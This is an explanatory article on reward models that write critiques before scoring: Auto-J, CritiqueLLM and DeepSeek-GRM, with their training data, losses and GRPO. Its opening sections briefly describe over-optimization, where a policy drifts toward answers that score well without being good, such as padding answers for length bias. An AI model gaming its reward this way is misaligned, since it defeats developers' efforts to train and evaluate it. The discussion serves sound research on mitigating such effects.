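# Reward models that write critiques before scoring: Auto-J, CritiqueLLM and DeepSeek-GRM

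## Scalar reward models and what a written critique replaces

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to pick out the best answer or to train the language model towards higher-scoring ones. Such training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shapes much of how chat assistants respond. A typical reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Since 2023, researchers have also built generative reward models, which write an assessment of the answer and give the score as part of the text. Three of these come from Chinese groups: Auto-J (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2023), CritiqueLLM (Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, 2023) and DeepSeek-GRM (DeepSeek and Tsinghua, 2025).

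Together, the Auto-J, CritiqueLLM and DeepSeek-GRM papers claim two main advantages for written critiques: the model should cope better with varied questions (generalization), and people should be able to read why an answer got its score (interpretability). The drawbacks are the extra computation needed to write a few hundred words for every score, and the risk that a judge which is itself a language model favours text like its own.

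### The training loop

The standard three-step recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Third, the language model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, answered prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Nobody has to read the answers in this last step, so training can use far more of them than contractors could rank.

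It is an imperfect stand-in, though. A policy under training can drift towards answers that score well without being good, a failure known as over-optimization. To hold it back, Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy on the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, π_start(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty, known as the "KL penalty". Nearly every later recipe has some version of this penalty. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so even a good judge's agreement with people may fall well short of 100%.

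A reward model is also useful when the policy isn't trained. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes this from rejection sampling, where developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers.

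### From a preference to a number

The contractors' rankings show which of two answers is better, but not how good either one is. To get a number out of them, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952; the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it as the common training objective for scalar reward models. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

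loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer people preferred and 0.4 to the one they rejected. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the choice people made. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. The gradient with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ, so the correction also grows with the error, from 0.31 in the first case to 0.69 in the second.

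Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a scalar reward has meaning only in comparison with others from the same model. Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their scores afterwards so that the example answers written by contractors averaged zero.

Where does the number come from inside the network? A language model has two parts, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out in its preliminaries. The backbone reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns it into a hidden representation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns that list into a score for every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers take the unembedding matrix off and put a single row of weights in its place. That row is the scalar head:

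- *Scalar:* prompt and answer → backbone → hidden representation at the last token → scalar head → 1.2
- *Generative:* prompt and answer → backbone → unembedding matrix → next token, over and over → a critique that ends in "Rating: 7"

The scalar model needs only one pass through the network to score a response, while the generative model needs one for every token it writes, so a 300-token critique takes about 300 sequential passes.

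### Complaints against the single number

The plainest complaint is that the number comes without reasons. A score of 0.4 may mean that the answer has a fact wrong, or that it is rude, or merely too short, and a developer who wants to know has to guess. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, the Auto-J paper, argue that explanations make an evaluation more reliable and make it easier for people to take part in it. (This assumes that the explanation has something to do with the score, which needs evidence of its own.)

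Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, the DeepSeek-GRM paper, that running a scalar model again on the same input gains nothing because it returns the same score each time. A generative model samples the words of its critique, so a second critique may catch a fault that the first one missed. Repeatability is a virtue in most measuring instruments, so this objection to scalar models has force only if the extra critiques improve the score.

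A reward model can also lower its loss by using any surface feature that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not people cared about that feature. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, length is an easy predictor, and a policy trained against the resulting scores will pad its answers. Lambert lists length bias as a known problem with RLHF. Writing a critique may not fix this, because the judge still has to decide what to write.

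Critique-writing models have not replaced the scalar design. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is simple, takes little compute to run, and beats DeepSeek-GRM on verifiable tasks, whose answers a rule can check, such as sums or programs with tests. Lambert, in a revision from September 2026, still describes a linear head on a language model as the most common way to implement a reward model, and judges that generative reward models tend to trail existing ones on the standard tests.

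### Kinds of reward model

Liu and colleagues classify reward models by their output. A scalar model outputs only a number. A semi-scalar model writes a critique, which a scalar head then uses to produce the number. A generative model writes only text, and a small program extracts the score from it. Each kind can be pointwise, scoring each answer separately, or pairwise, choosing the better of two.

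Take the question of how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is "ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" and answer B is "three minutes". The outputs might look like this (the examples are invented):

| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A: 1.2. B: 0.4. | +0.8 (a positive number means A is better) |
| Semi-scalar | A: "Right time, useful tip." 1.2. B: "Far too short." 0.4. | "B would leave the yolk runny." Probability of the verdict "A": 0.69 |
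| Generative | "A has the right time and adds a tip: 8. B would leave the yolk runny: 3." | "B would leave the yolk runny. The better answer is A." |

The semi-scalar pairwise variant has no separate head. It uses the probability that the model assigns to the verdict token in place of a head's output.

A pairwise model cannot evaluate a single answer, and it usually needs additional methods to handle more than two. Liu and colleagues chose the generative pointwise type because it handles any number of answers and its output varies across repeated samples.

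Papers use "pointwise" in different senses. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, applies it when the judge sees one answer at a time. *CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines pointwise grading as producing a critique and a rating for one text. DeepSeek-GRM can read several answers side by side but still counts as pointwise because it gives each answer its own score. That score may therefore depend on the other answers in the group.

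### Group-relative policy optimization

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek later introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need that network. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the reward model scores them all. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6, the standard deviation is about 1.41, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm makes every token of the first answer more probable and every token of the last one less probable. To limit how far the policy moves, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set ratio in the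 intended direction, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting point.

GRPO compares scores only within a group, so their overall scale doesn't matter. But if all four answers in a group get a 7, they give the policy no training signal, and a judge that gives only whole-number scores can easily produce such ties. Lambert also points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where the scores barely differ, so a small and perhaps accidental difference between two scores can have a large effect on the policy. The DeepSeek project also uses GRPO to train the reward model itself.

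### GPT-4 as a judge, and the wish for open ones

Asking a language model for a verdict became common in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, for which existing tests were a poor guide to what people like. GPT-4 received a question, two answers and instructions to compare the answers without regard to their order or length, write a short explanation, and then declare A, B or a tie. After corrections for some known biases, its verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, the same level of agreement the study found between people. By June, a public ranking of chatbots showed grades assigned by GPT-4 next to a rating from 42,000 user votes (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023).

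Although the judges were instructed not to be swayed by length, all those that Zheng and colleagues tried were prone to prefer answers padded with repetitive lists, GPT-4 much less than the others. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own answers, which they called self-enhancement bias, but had too little data to tell. The more usual name now is self-preference, which means favouring those answers more than their quality merits. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) extends the term to the outputs of similar models.

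The last clause of that definition makes the bias hard to measure. A strong model may put its own answers first because they are the best. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges which handle images as well as text tend to give their own answers higher average scores, but a higher average could reflect either favouritism or merit. For a judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, GPT-4 is one of the related models.

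For research groups, GPT-4 had more immediate drawbacks. Auto-J cites the cost of calling it at scale and the difficulty of reproducing results, since OpenAI may change the model behind the API at any time. CritiqueLLM adds unstable service and the risk of leaking data. The two projects also focused on different languages. Auto-J removed all non-English examples from its data, though a smaller bilingual version appeared later. CritiqueLLM based its list of tasks on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test set, and collected answers from GPT-4 and from Chinese models such as ChatGLM, Baichuan2 and Ernie Bot.

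### The three projects

Auto-J is a 13-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on GPT-4's judgments of answers in 58 kinds of task, from e-mail writing to mathematics. It can compare two answers or grade a single answer, and it writes its reasons before giving a verdict.

CritiqueLLM also learned from critiques that GPT-4 wrote, but Ke and colleagues first showed GPT-4 a reference answer so that its critiques would be more specific. CritiqueLLM too handles single answers and pairs, with or without a reference.

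DeepSeek-GRM, whose main version has 27 billion parameters, first generates principles, which are its criteria for judging answers to the question. It then writes a critique and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues trained it partly by reinforcement learning and designed it to perform better with repeated sampling.

Li and colleagues present Auto-J, and Ke and colleagues present CritiqueLLM, mainly as tools for evaluating language models. Li and colleagues mention generative reward modelling only as a potential use, which they tested with best-of-N, and Ke and colleagues offer their critiques as written feedback for improving answers. Only DeepSeek-GRM was a reward model from the start. A policy in training moves towards whatever its reward model scores highly, while the answers an evaluator grades have not been tuned to its scores. Good agreement with people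 on a fixed set of answers is therefore weaker support for using a model in training than for using it to evaluate.

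## How Auto-J and CritiqueLLM were trained on GPT-4's judgments

Auto-J and CritiqueLLM both learned to judge by imitation. Their developers collected questions and answers, had GPT-4 write judgments of them, and fine-tuned a smaller open model to reproduce what GPT-4 had written. Researchers call this distillation: training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The loss is the usual one for language models:

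loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input (instructions, question, and the answer or answers to judge), yₜ is the t-th token of GPT-4's judgment, and p is the probability the smaller model assigns to that token given the input and the judgment's earlier tokens. The sum includes only the judgment's tokens.

A scalar reward model's loss depends entirely on how it scores the preferred answer against the rejected one. In distillation the verdict is a handful of tokens out of perhaps several hundred, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the critique. A model could get better at sounding like GPT-4 without getting better at picking the right answer. (For Auto-J, at least, writing critiques did little harm: a version that Li and colleagues trained to output only the verdict agreed with people about as often.)

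The Auto-J and CritiqueLLM teams both found that simply asking GPT-4 for judgments didn't give them good enough training data.

### Auto-J's scenarios and criteria

For Auto-J, Li and colleagues defined 58 kinds of task, or scenarios, including correcting code, planning an event and a catch-all for everything else. They wrote criteria for each scenario by hand, 332 in total.

The criteria for "planning" include whether a plan sets out its tasks and timeline clearly, whether its steps are feasible, whether it is creative, and whether it covers essentials such as logistics and budget. Two more deal with structure and layout. Another six also apply to other scenarios: following every instruction, accuracy, richness of information, harmlessness, text quality, and working out what the user wants when the request is unclear.

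In the project's code repository, Li and colleagues gave each criterion a weight, but they marked the weights as abandoned. Dropping them may have been right, because under "planning" layout had a weight of 5 and accuracy only 4. They kept the layout criterion, which encourages headings, bullet points and tables, so a judge trained on it may well reward formatting for its own sake.

### Sorting the public data

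The queries and answers came from seven public datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for one. Each example has a query, two answers by language models and a human label marking the first answer as better, the second as better, or the two as tied. Li and colleagues kept only the first exchange of longer conversations.

Each query had to be labeled with a scenario so that GPT-4 could apply the right criteria. Some of the datasets contain only one kind of task, but Chatbot Arena users ask about anything, so Li and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter classifier to label queries by scenario. They first trained it on about ten queries per scenario, brainstormed with ChatGPT. Then they ran it on real queries, checked up to 50 of its labels per scenario by hand, and retrained it on the corrected examples.

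The final classifier labelled 72.6% of its test queries correctly. If it did about as well on the rest of the data, GPT-4 judged roughly a quarter of the queries under the wrong scenario's criteria. This probably affected the judgments less than the error rate suggests, because many scenarios share the general criteria, and for comparisons GPT-4 was told to ignore any criterion that didn't suit the query.

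### Comparisons, filtered by human labels

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers by giving it the scenario's criteria as a system message (standing instructions placed before the user's text), followed by the query and both answers. They asked it to pick out only the criteria that separated the two answers, add any other deciding factors, and finish with a decision in fixed wording. For exam-type questions, which need reasoning, GPT-4 first had to work out its own answer. They then used a set of rules to reformat each judgment as a list of key factors followed by the decision.

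Li and colleagues discarded any judgment whose verdict differed from the human label and any that the rules couldn't convert. They collected up to 100 judgments per scenario and ended up with 3,436 pairs. Chatbot Arena supplied 2,801 of these (82%), so Auto-J learned to compare mostly from questions typed by real users.

The coverage is uneven. Twenty-two scenarios reached the limit of 100 pairs, while note summarization has two and code simplification has one. Any skill Auto-J has at judging simplified code must come mainly from the other code scenarios and its base model.

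Every verdict in the training set matched one that people had reached independently, so Auto-J wasn't only imitating GPT-4. But people hadn't written or checked the reasons. If GPT-4 chose the right answer because of a nonexistent fault, the judgment still passed the filter and Auto-J learned to imitate it.

The filter also favours clear-cut cases. It kept a tie only if both GPT-4 and the human voter had called it one. Just 7% of the training pairs are ties, compared with 27% of the pairs in the test set that Li and colleagues built largely from the same sources. Auto-J therefore had little training in recognizing when two answers are about equally good.

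### Single answers and the trip to France

Li and colleagues also took 960 single answers from Chatbot Arena, spread across the scenarios. When the system message included the criteria, GPT-4's critiques stuck too closely to them and missed other faults. So they had GPT-4 critique each answer twice, once with the criteria and once without, and told it to write only about shortcomings and to quote details. In a third run, GPT-4 merged the two critiques and gave a rating from 1 to 10.

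The paper uses the same example for all three runs. A user asked for a five-day trip plan for France, and a chatbot proposed one day each in Paris, Versailles, Montmartre and the Côte d'Azur, leaving the fifth day unplanned.

Without the criteria, GPT-4 wrote a short critique with two complaints: the journey to the Côte d'Azur would take up much of day four, and there was no day five. With the criteria, it also mentioned the missing day, then went through the criteria in turn. It said the plan gave no times of day (clarity), put too many big sights into one day (feasibility), kept to popular tourist sights (creativity), and left out the budget (thoroughness). The merged critique includes the complaints from both and gives the plan a 5.

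None of the three texts mentions that the plan includes a high-speed train from Paris to Versailles. Versailles is just outside Paris, and visitors normally take a suburban train. GPT-4's list of criteria included accuracy, which can remind a judge to look for errors but doesn't supply the facts needed to spot them.

The repository lists a cost of 0.0473, presumably in dollars, for one of these GPT-4 calls on the France plan. At that rate, three calls for each of 960 answers would have cost about $140, a small sum for producing training critiques, even though GPT-4 was the most expensive judge at the time.

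Chatbot Arena's votes come without scores, so Li and colleagues had no human ratings to check GPT-4's against. GPT-4 rated harshly. Only 34 of its 960 ratings were 7 or higher, and the most common was around 6. Asking it only for shortcomings probably lowered the ratings. Auto-J learned the same scale, which in practice runs from about 1 to 6. The low average doesn't matter for ranking answers, but ties are more likely with so few scores in regular use.

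### Training Auto-J without the criteria

In early experiments, Li and colleagues included the scenario's criteria in Auto-J's input, as they had for GPT-4. The resulting models did poorly and often merely paraphrased the criteria, though the paper gives no figures for this. This is probably because GPT-4's judgments tend to echo the criteria, so the model can lower its loss by copying from the input without processing the answer closely.

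They therefore removed the criteria from the input and left GPT-4's judgments unchanged. In this technique, called context distillation, a model trains on text that its teacher wrote using instructions the model doesn't see. For the France plan, Auto-J's input was a short request for a critique and a rating, followed by the query and the answer. The target was the merged critique, including the complaint about the budget. To predict that complaint, Auto-J had to learn that plans should have budgets.

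This makes Auto-J simple to use, since nobody has to classify a query or look up criteria before asking for a judgment. But the criteria are now implicit in the model's weights, so a developer who thinks the model gives layout too much weight can't delete that criterion from a list.

Judges that compare two answers often favour one because of its position, whether first or second. To counter this, Li and colleagues added a copy of every pair with the answers in reverse order, and swapped "Response 1" and "Response 2" throughout GPT-4's judgment. If the France plan is Response 1 and loses to a complete plan, then in the copy it is Response 2 and still loses, with the same complaints. Position therefore no longer predicts the verdict. The swap doubled the comparisons to 6,872. To keep the balance between comparisons and single-answer judgments, they also included each single answer twice, giving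 1,920 single-answer examples.

Auto-J is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2-13B-chat, an open chat model from Meta. It was trained on comparisons of two answers and ratings of single answers together, so the wording of the request determines which kind of judgment it gives. Training took five passes through the data, or 675 weight updates, on eight GPUs. Without the duplicates, the training set has only 4,396 judgments. That is a small fraction of the number used to train InstructGPT's reward model, but Auto-J started from a chat model that could already write a passable critique.

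### CritiqueLLM's first recipe: scores tied to a reference

Where Li and colleagues relied on criteria for each kind of task, Ke and colleagues relied on the reference answer.

In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Ke and colleagues found that when they simply asked GPT-4 to rate Chinese answers, most of the ratings were near the top or bottom of the scale, especially when GPT-4 had no reference answer. A judge trained on such ratings learns little about the answers in between.

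Their remedy follows the grading method that Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) developed for the Chinese test set AlignBench. The two teams overlap heavily, and the AlignBench paper introduces CritiqueLLM as its companion judge. GPT-4 drafted a reference answer to each AlignBench question, and people corrected it. When GPT-4 later graded a model's answer, it saw the reference, which was set at 8 out of 10, and rules that described each band of scores by comparison with the reference. With these rules, GPT-4 gave far fewer 9s and 10s than with a general grading prompt, and its scores were distributed more like those of human graders.

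The first version of CritiqueLLM had similar rules. GPT-4 was to give an answer a 5 or 6 if its disadvantages outweighed its advantages, a 7 or 8 if it was about as good as the reference, and a 9 or 10 if it was better than the reference in most respects. An answer with no notable strengths or weaknesses was to get about 7.

But a judge often has to work without a reference, so Ke and colleagues wanted training data for that case too. In a second turn of the same conversation, they had GPT-4 rewrite its critique to remove any sign of the reference. The score could change by at most one point. They had also tried asking for reference-free critiques directly, with detailed scoring rules, but GPT-4 again gave extreme ratings.

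Most of the queries in this version were synthetic, unlike Auto-J's. Ke and colleagues collected 706 queries, had ChatGPT expand them to about 260,000, and filtered those for variety, quality and difficulty until 1,000 remained. Ten models, from GPT-4 down to small open ones, then answered the queries so that the training data would include both good and bad answers. Ke and colleagues trained judges with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters. They trained separate judges for use with and without references, because mixing the two kinds of data made the judges worse in both settings.

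### Eval-Instruct

The version of the paper that Ke and colleagues published in August 2024 has a new method and a new model. They begin by arguing that most other judge models are trained on whatever GPT-4 writes when asked directly for an evaluation, and that these models write uninformative critiques, particularly when there is no reference. For example, calling an answer "detailed and relevant" doesn't help separate a good answer from a slightly better one, because the description fits so many answers.

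This criticism partly applies to Auto-J. Its criteria gave GPT-4 more guidance than a request alone would, but no information about what a correct answer would contain.

Eval-Instruct, the new method, begins with one detailed kind of critique and converts it into the others. For each query, Ke and colleagues took GPT-4's answer, checked it by hand and revised it where necessary. They call the result a pseudo-reference, since a model wrote most of it. GPT-4 then graded each of the other models' answers against the pseudo-reference, one at a time. Two kinds of prompt turn these critiques into further training data:

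- *Single to paired.* GPT-4 receives the critiques of two answers to the same query, reconsiders them, and writes a comparison that draws on both.
- *Referenced to reference-free.* GPT-4 receives a critique together with the reference and the answer or answers, and rewrites the critique without mentioning the reference. It may still use facts from the reference. It may correct important errors in the critique, but should change the score or verdict only if an error seriously affects it.

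Ke and colleagues had GPT-4 turn critiques of single answers, written with a reference, into comparisons without one. GPT-4 did this in two ways for each pair of answers. On the first path, it compared the answers using the reference and then removed the reference from the comparison. On the second, it removed the reference from each single critique and then compared the answers. Ke and colleagues discarded the 7.7% of pairs for which the two verdicts differed.

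The intermediate critiques are useful as training data too, so the process yields four datasets:

| | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 12,102 | 12,095 |
| Pairs | 6,190 | 5,428 |

### The France query in Eval-Instruct

The request for a five-day trip to France illustrates the conversions. Ke and colleagues didn't use this query, so the critiques below are invented to fit their method. Answer A is the four-day plan from Auto-J's data. Answer B covers all five days but says little about transport. The pseudo-reference covers five days and includes a suburban train to Versailles.

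| Stage | Critique |
|---|---|
| Single, with reference | A: "The reference plans five days, but this answer only four. It also suggests a high-speed train to Versailles where the reference has a suburban one. 4." B: "Covers all five days, like the reference, but with less on transport. 7." |
| Path 1: compare | "B matches the reference's five days. A leaves out a day and has the wrong train to Versailles. B is better." |
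| Path 1: remove reference | "B covers the full five days. A leaves out a day, and Versailles is a suburban train ride from Paris. B is better." |
| Path 2: remove reference | A: "Only four of the five days, and the wrong kind of train to Versailles. 4." B: "A complete plan that needs more on transport. 7." |
| Path 2: compare | "A is a day short and mistaken about the train. B is complete. B is better." |

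Both paths favour B, so the pair stays in the data. If GPT-4 had called it a tie on the second path, the pair would have been removed.

The reference lets GPT-4 notice the error about the train, which it missed in Auto-J's data, and the critique still mentions the error after the reference is removed. AlignBench's grading dimensions alone probably wouldn't have led GPT-4 to the error. For requests for advice, the dimensions are correctness, user satisfaction, fairness and responsibility, and creativity. These are much more general than Auto-J's twelve criteria for plans, so in Ke and colleagues' method the specific points have to come from the reference.

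The cross-check can miss GPT-4's initial mistakes because both paths start from the same critiques of individual answers. If GPT-4 misjudged answer A in its critique, both comparisons will probably repeat the mistake and agree. The low rate of disagreement shows that GPT-4 converts the critiques fairly consistently, but it is only weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

### Training CritiqueLLM

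Ke and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B on all four datasets. This open Chinese–English model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua has less than half as many parameters as Auto-J. Ke and colleagues reversed the order of the answers in each pair, as Li and colleagues had done for Auto-J, and included Auto-J's training data in their own.

In the first version of the paper, the best results came from a 66-billion-parameter model and the older two-turn recipe, not from this 6-billion-parameter judge. Both models are called CritiqueLLM, but figures for one don't apply to the other.

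An example in the paper shows the kind of critique Ke and colleagues wanted. A user asked for a passage expressing loneliness, expanded from a line of classical Chinese verse about withered vines, old trees and crows at dusk. The answer is suitably bleak until its last paragraph, where the narrator says that loneliness has taught independence and strength. Human graders gave it 3 out of 5. On a ten-point scale, ChatGPT gave it 8 and GPT-4 gave it 9, and neither objected to the ending. CritiqueLLM gave it 7 and pointed out that the ending was a little too positive for the request.

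This is a single example, which Ke and colleagues chose. In it, CritiqueLLM and its teacher, GPT-4, both gave the passage 10 for factual correctness on the grounds that it contained no facts to check.

### The same teacher, with different help

Auto-J and CritiqueLLM learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgments word by word. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning, so neither was rewarded for reaching the right verdict through different reasoning. If GPT-4 tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, both models were likely to learn to overlook it too, and they could also pick up any bias GPT-4 has towards its own style of writing.

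Both teams also gave GPT-4 information that they withheld from their own model during training. Auto-J's team withheld the evaluation criteria, and CritiqueLLM's team withheld the reference answer in the reference-free half of its data.

The criteria are easier to do without than the reference. They are general and there are only 58 sets of them, so a model can plausibly absorb them from a few thousand examples. A reference contains facts about one question. If a model learns to write "Versailles is a suburban train ride from Paris" without seeing the reference, and doesn't already encode that fact, it is learning to state details it can't check. With a new question, it might then name an error that isn't there. This risk is an inference from the method. It would matter most for a small model and on questions with definite answers.

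The two projects also used human checks at different points. Auto-J's comparisons had to match human votes, but people didn't check the reasons given for them. For CritiqueLLM, people checked the pseudo-references that the reasons rest on, but the only check on the verdicts was whether GPT-4's judgments were consistent with each other. Neither project compared GPT-4's training scores for single answers with human scores, although a pointwise reward model has to produce scores of this kind.

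In December 2023, Li and colleagues released a bilingual version of Auto-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the original data and GPT-3.5's Chinese translation of it. They warn that its Chinese critiques sometimes contain English words and that it is weak at mathematics and code, including basic arithmetic.

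## How DeepSeek-GRM learns to write principles and critiques

GPT-4 used hand-written criteria or reference answers to write the training judgments for Auto-J and CritiqueLLM. Liu and colleagues wanted DeepSeek-GRM to judge any kind of question, including kinds nobody had listed beforehand. They had the model write its own criteria, or principles, for every question, and trained it to write ones that lead to the right verdict.

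### Do principles help a judge?

Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles improve the judgments of models that hadn't been trained to write them. They ran GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, on Chat Hard, a set of 456 questions in RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Each question has a better and a worse answer, and the worse one often looks good at first glance. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it prefers the better answer.

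GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles and 75.9 when it wrote its own first, a difference of one pair out of 456. Liu and colleagues then kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. With these filtered principles, GPT-4o scored 77.8 and Gemma's score rose from 59.1 to 68.0. Liu and colleagues concluded that a model's own unfiltered principles do little to improve its judgments, but good principles can improve them considerably.

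Most of the support for the second conclusion comes from Gemma, which got about 40 more pairs right. GPT-4o got only eight more, which could easily be chance. The filter is also a problem because it uses the correct verdict, which a judge doesn't normally have. A principle written after reading both answers can reveal the winner. If the question is how long to boil an egg and only one answer mentions cold water, the principle "says how to cool the egg" practically identifies that answer. So some of the gain may come from leaked verdicts rather than better criteria.

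Still, the experiment gave Liu and colleagues a training target. If some of a model's principles lead to better verdicts than others, training can make the model more likely to write those principles, and the trained judge won't need a filter.

### Weighted criteria, analysis, scores

The resulting method is self-principled critique tuning (SPCT). It treats principles as part of the judge's output, where earlier methods usually supplied criteria as input. For a question x and answers y₁ … yₙ, the model generates text in two steps:

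principles ~ π( · | x, y₁ … yₙ)

critique ~ π( · | x, y₁ … yₙ, principles)

The symbol ~ means "sampled from", and π is the same network both times. In practice, the model writes one continuous text, and a program extracts the scores S₁ … Sₙ from the end. Because the principles come first, they can influence every word of the critique. Training on the final scores can also change how the model writes principles, which wouldn't be possible if a person wrote them.

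The prompt lists a few general criteria, such as following instructions and being useful, and asks for criteria specific to the question, with weights. The model then compares the answers and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Take the question about boiling an egg for a firm yolk again, now with a third answer: A is "ten minutes, then cool it in cold water", B is "three minutes", and C is "ten minutes". An invented output in this format would be:

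- *Specific criteria:* correct time (60%), practical help (30%), brevity (10%).
- *Analysis:* A and C give a time that sets the yolk, while B would leave it runny. A also explains how to stop the egg from cooking further.
- *Scores:* 9, 2, 7.

The percentages DeepSeek-GRM gives its principles are only text. The program reads the three scores without checking that they follow from the percentages, so the model could give correctness 60% and then score the answers mainly on style. DeepSeek-GRM is still more open than Auto-J, whose criteria are implicit in its parameters after training, because a developer can read "brevity (10%)" and disagree with it.

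CritiqueLLM needed different training data for single answers and pairs, whereas DeepSeek-GRM handles both by changing only the number of scores it writes.

### Fine-tuning on filtered critiques

Training has two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the model the format and gives it a reasonable starting level of skill. It is a form of distillation. DeepSeek-V2.5, a chat model released in 2024, wrote principles and critiques for questions whose best answer was already known from preference labels. Liu and colleagues sampled several critiques for each question and filtered them in two ways.

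The DeepSeek-GRM researchers rejected every critique that picked the wrong answer. They also dropped a question if all of its critiques were right, since the model would learn little from an easy question. If two of three critiques of the egg answers correctly ranked A first, the researchers would keep those two and discard the third. If all three ranked A first, they would discard all three.

Like DeepSeek-GRM's filter, Auto-J's rejected wrong verdicts, but it kept the easy cases. Removing the easy cases leaves questions that DeepSeek-V2.5 judged correctly only some of the time, where the wording of the principles is more likely to matter.

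But like Auto-J's filter, this one keeps critiques that reach the right verdict for false reasons. For example, it keeps a critique that picks the right answer, A, because "cold water makes eggs more nutritious."

### Hinted sampling and its shortcuts

For some questions, DeepSeek-V2.5 rarely or never picked the right answer, so the filter would have removed the hardest questions as well as the easiest. To keep some of the hard ones, Liu and colleagues used what they call hinted sampling, adding a line to the prompt that begins "The best response is: Response" and ends with the number of the preferred answer. The model then only had to give reasons for preferring that answer.

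"Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling" reports that hinted critiques, which the model writes after being shown the correct verdict, sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. For example, suppose two responses give different results for a long calculation. Without a hint, a judge has to work through the steps to find out which result is right, but the hint lets it skip them and just write "Response 2 reaches the correct result." This critique is true and its verdict matches the label, so it passes the filter, but learning to write such critiques doesn't teach a model to check a calculation.

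CritiqueLLM's reference-free data carries a similar risk, but a reference contains material that can be used in a critique. With a hint, the teacher gets only the verdict and has to make up the rest of the critique.

Because of the shortcuts, Liu and colleagues went beyond imitation. In their second stage, the model reaches its own verdicts and learns from whether they were right.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

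The second stage uses GRPO, the algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Here the judge is itself the policy. It reads a question with its answers and writes a group of critiques, and a simple rule compares each critique's scores with the preference label. If answer b is the best according to the label, the reward for a critique is:

R = +1 if S_b > S_i for every other answer i

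R = −1 otherwise

No second reward model is needed, because the label settles whether the judge was right. (When there is only one answer to judge, the rule instead requires its score to equal the label.)

For the egg question, the label says that A is best. Suppose the model writes four critiques:

| Critique | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
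| 1 | 9 | 2 | 7 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | −1 | −0.58 |

The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Critique 1 is 1.5 above the average, so its advantage is 1.5 / 0.87, or about +1.73. The others are each 0.5 below the average. GRPO makes every token of critique 1, including its principles, more probable and every token of the other three less probable.

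Critiques 2 and 4 put A in a tie for the highest score, but they get the same −1 as critique 3, which scored C above A. This rule treats a tie for first place as a failure, so the judge learns to avoid such ties. That is useful if its scores will later train another model with GRPO, where equal scores give no signal. But the judge also can't earn a reward for recognizing that two answers are equally good.

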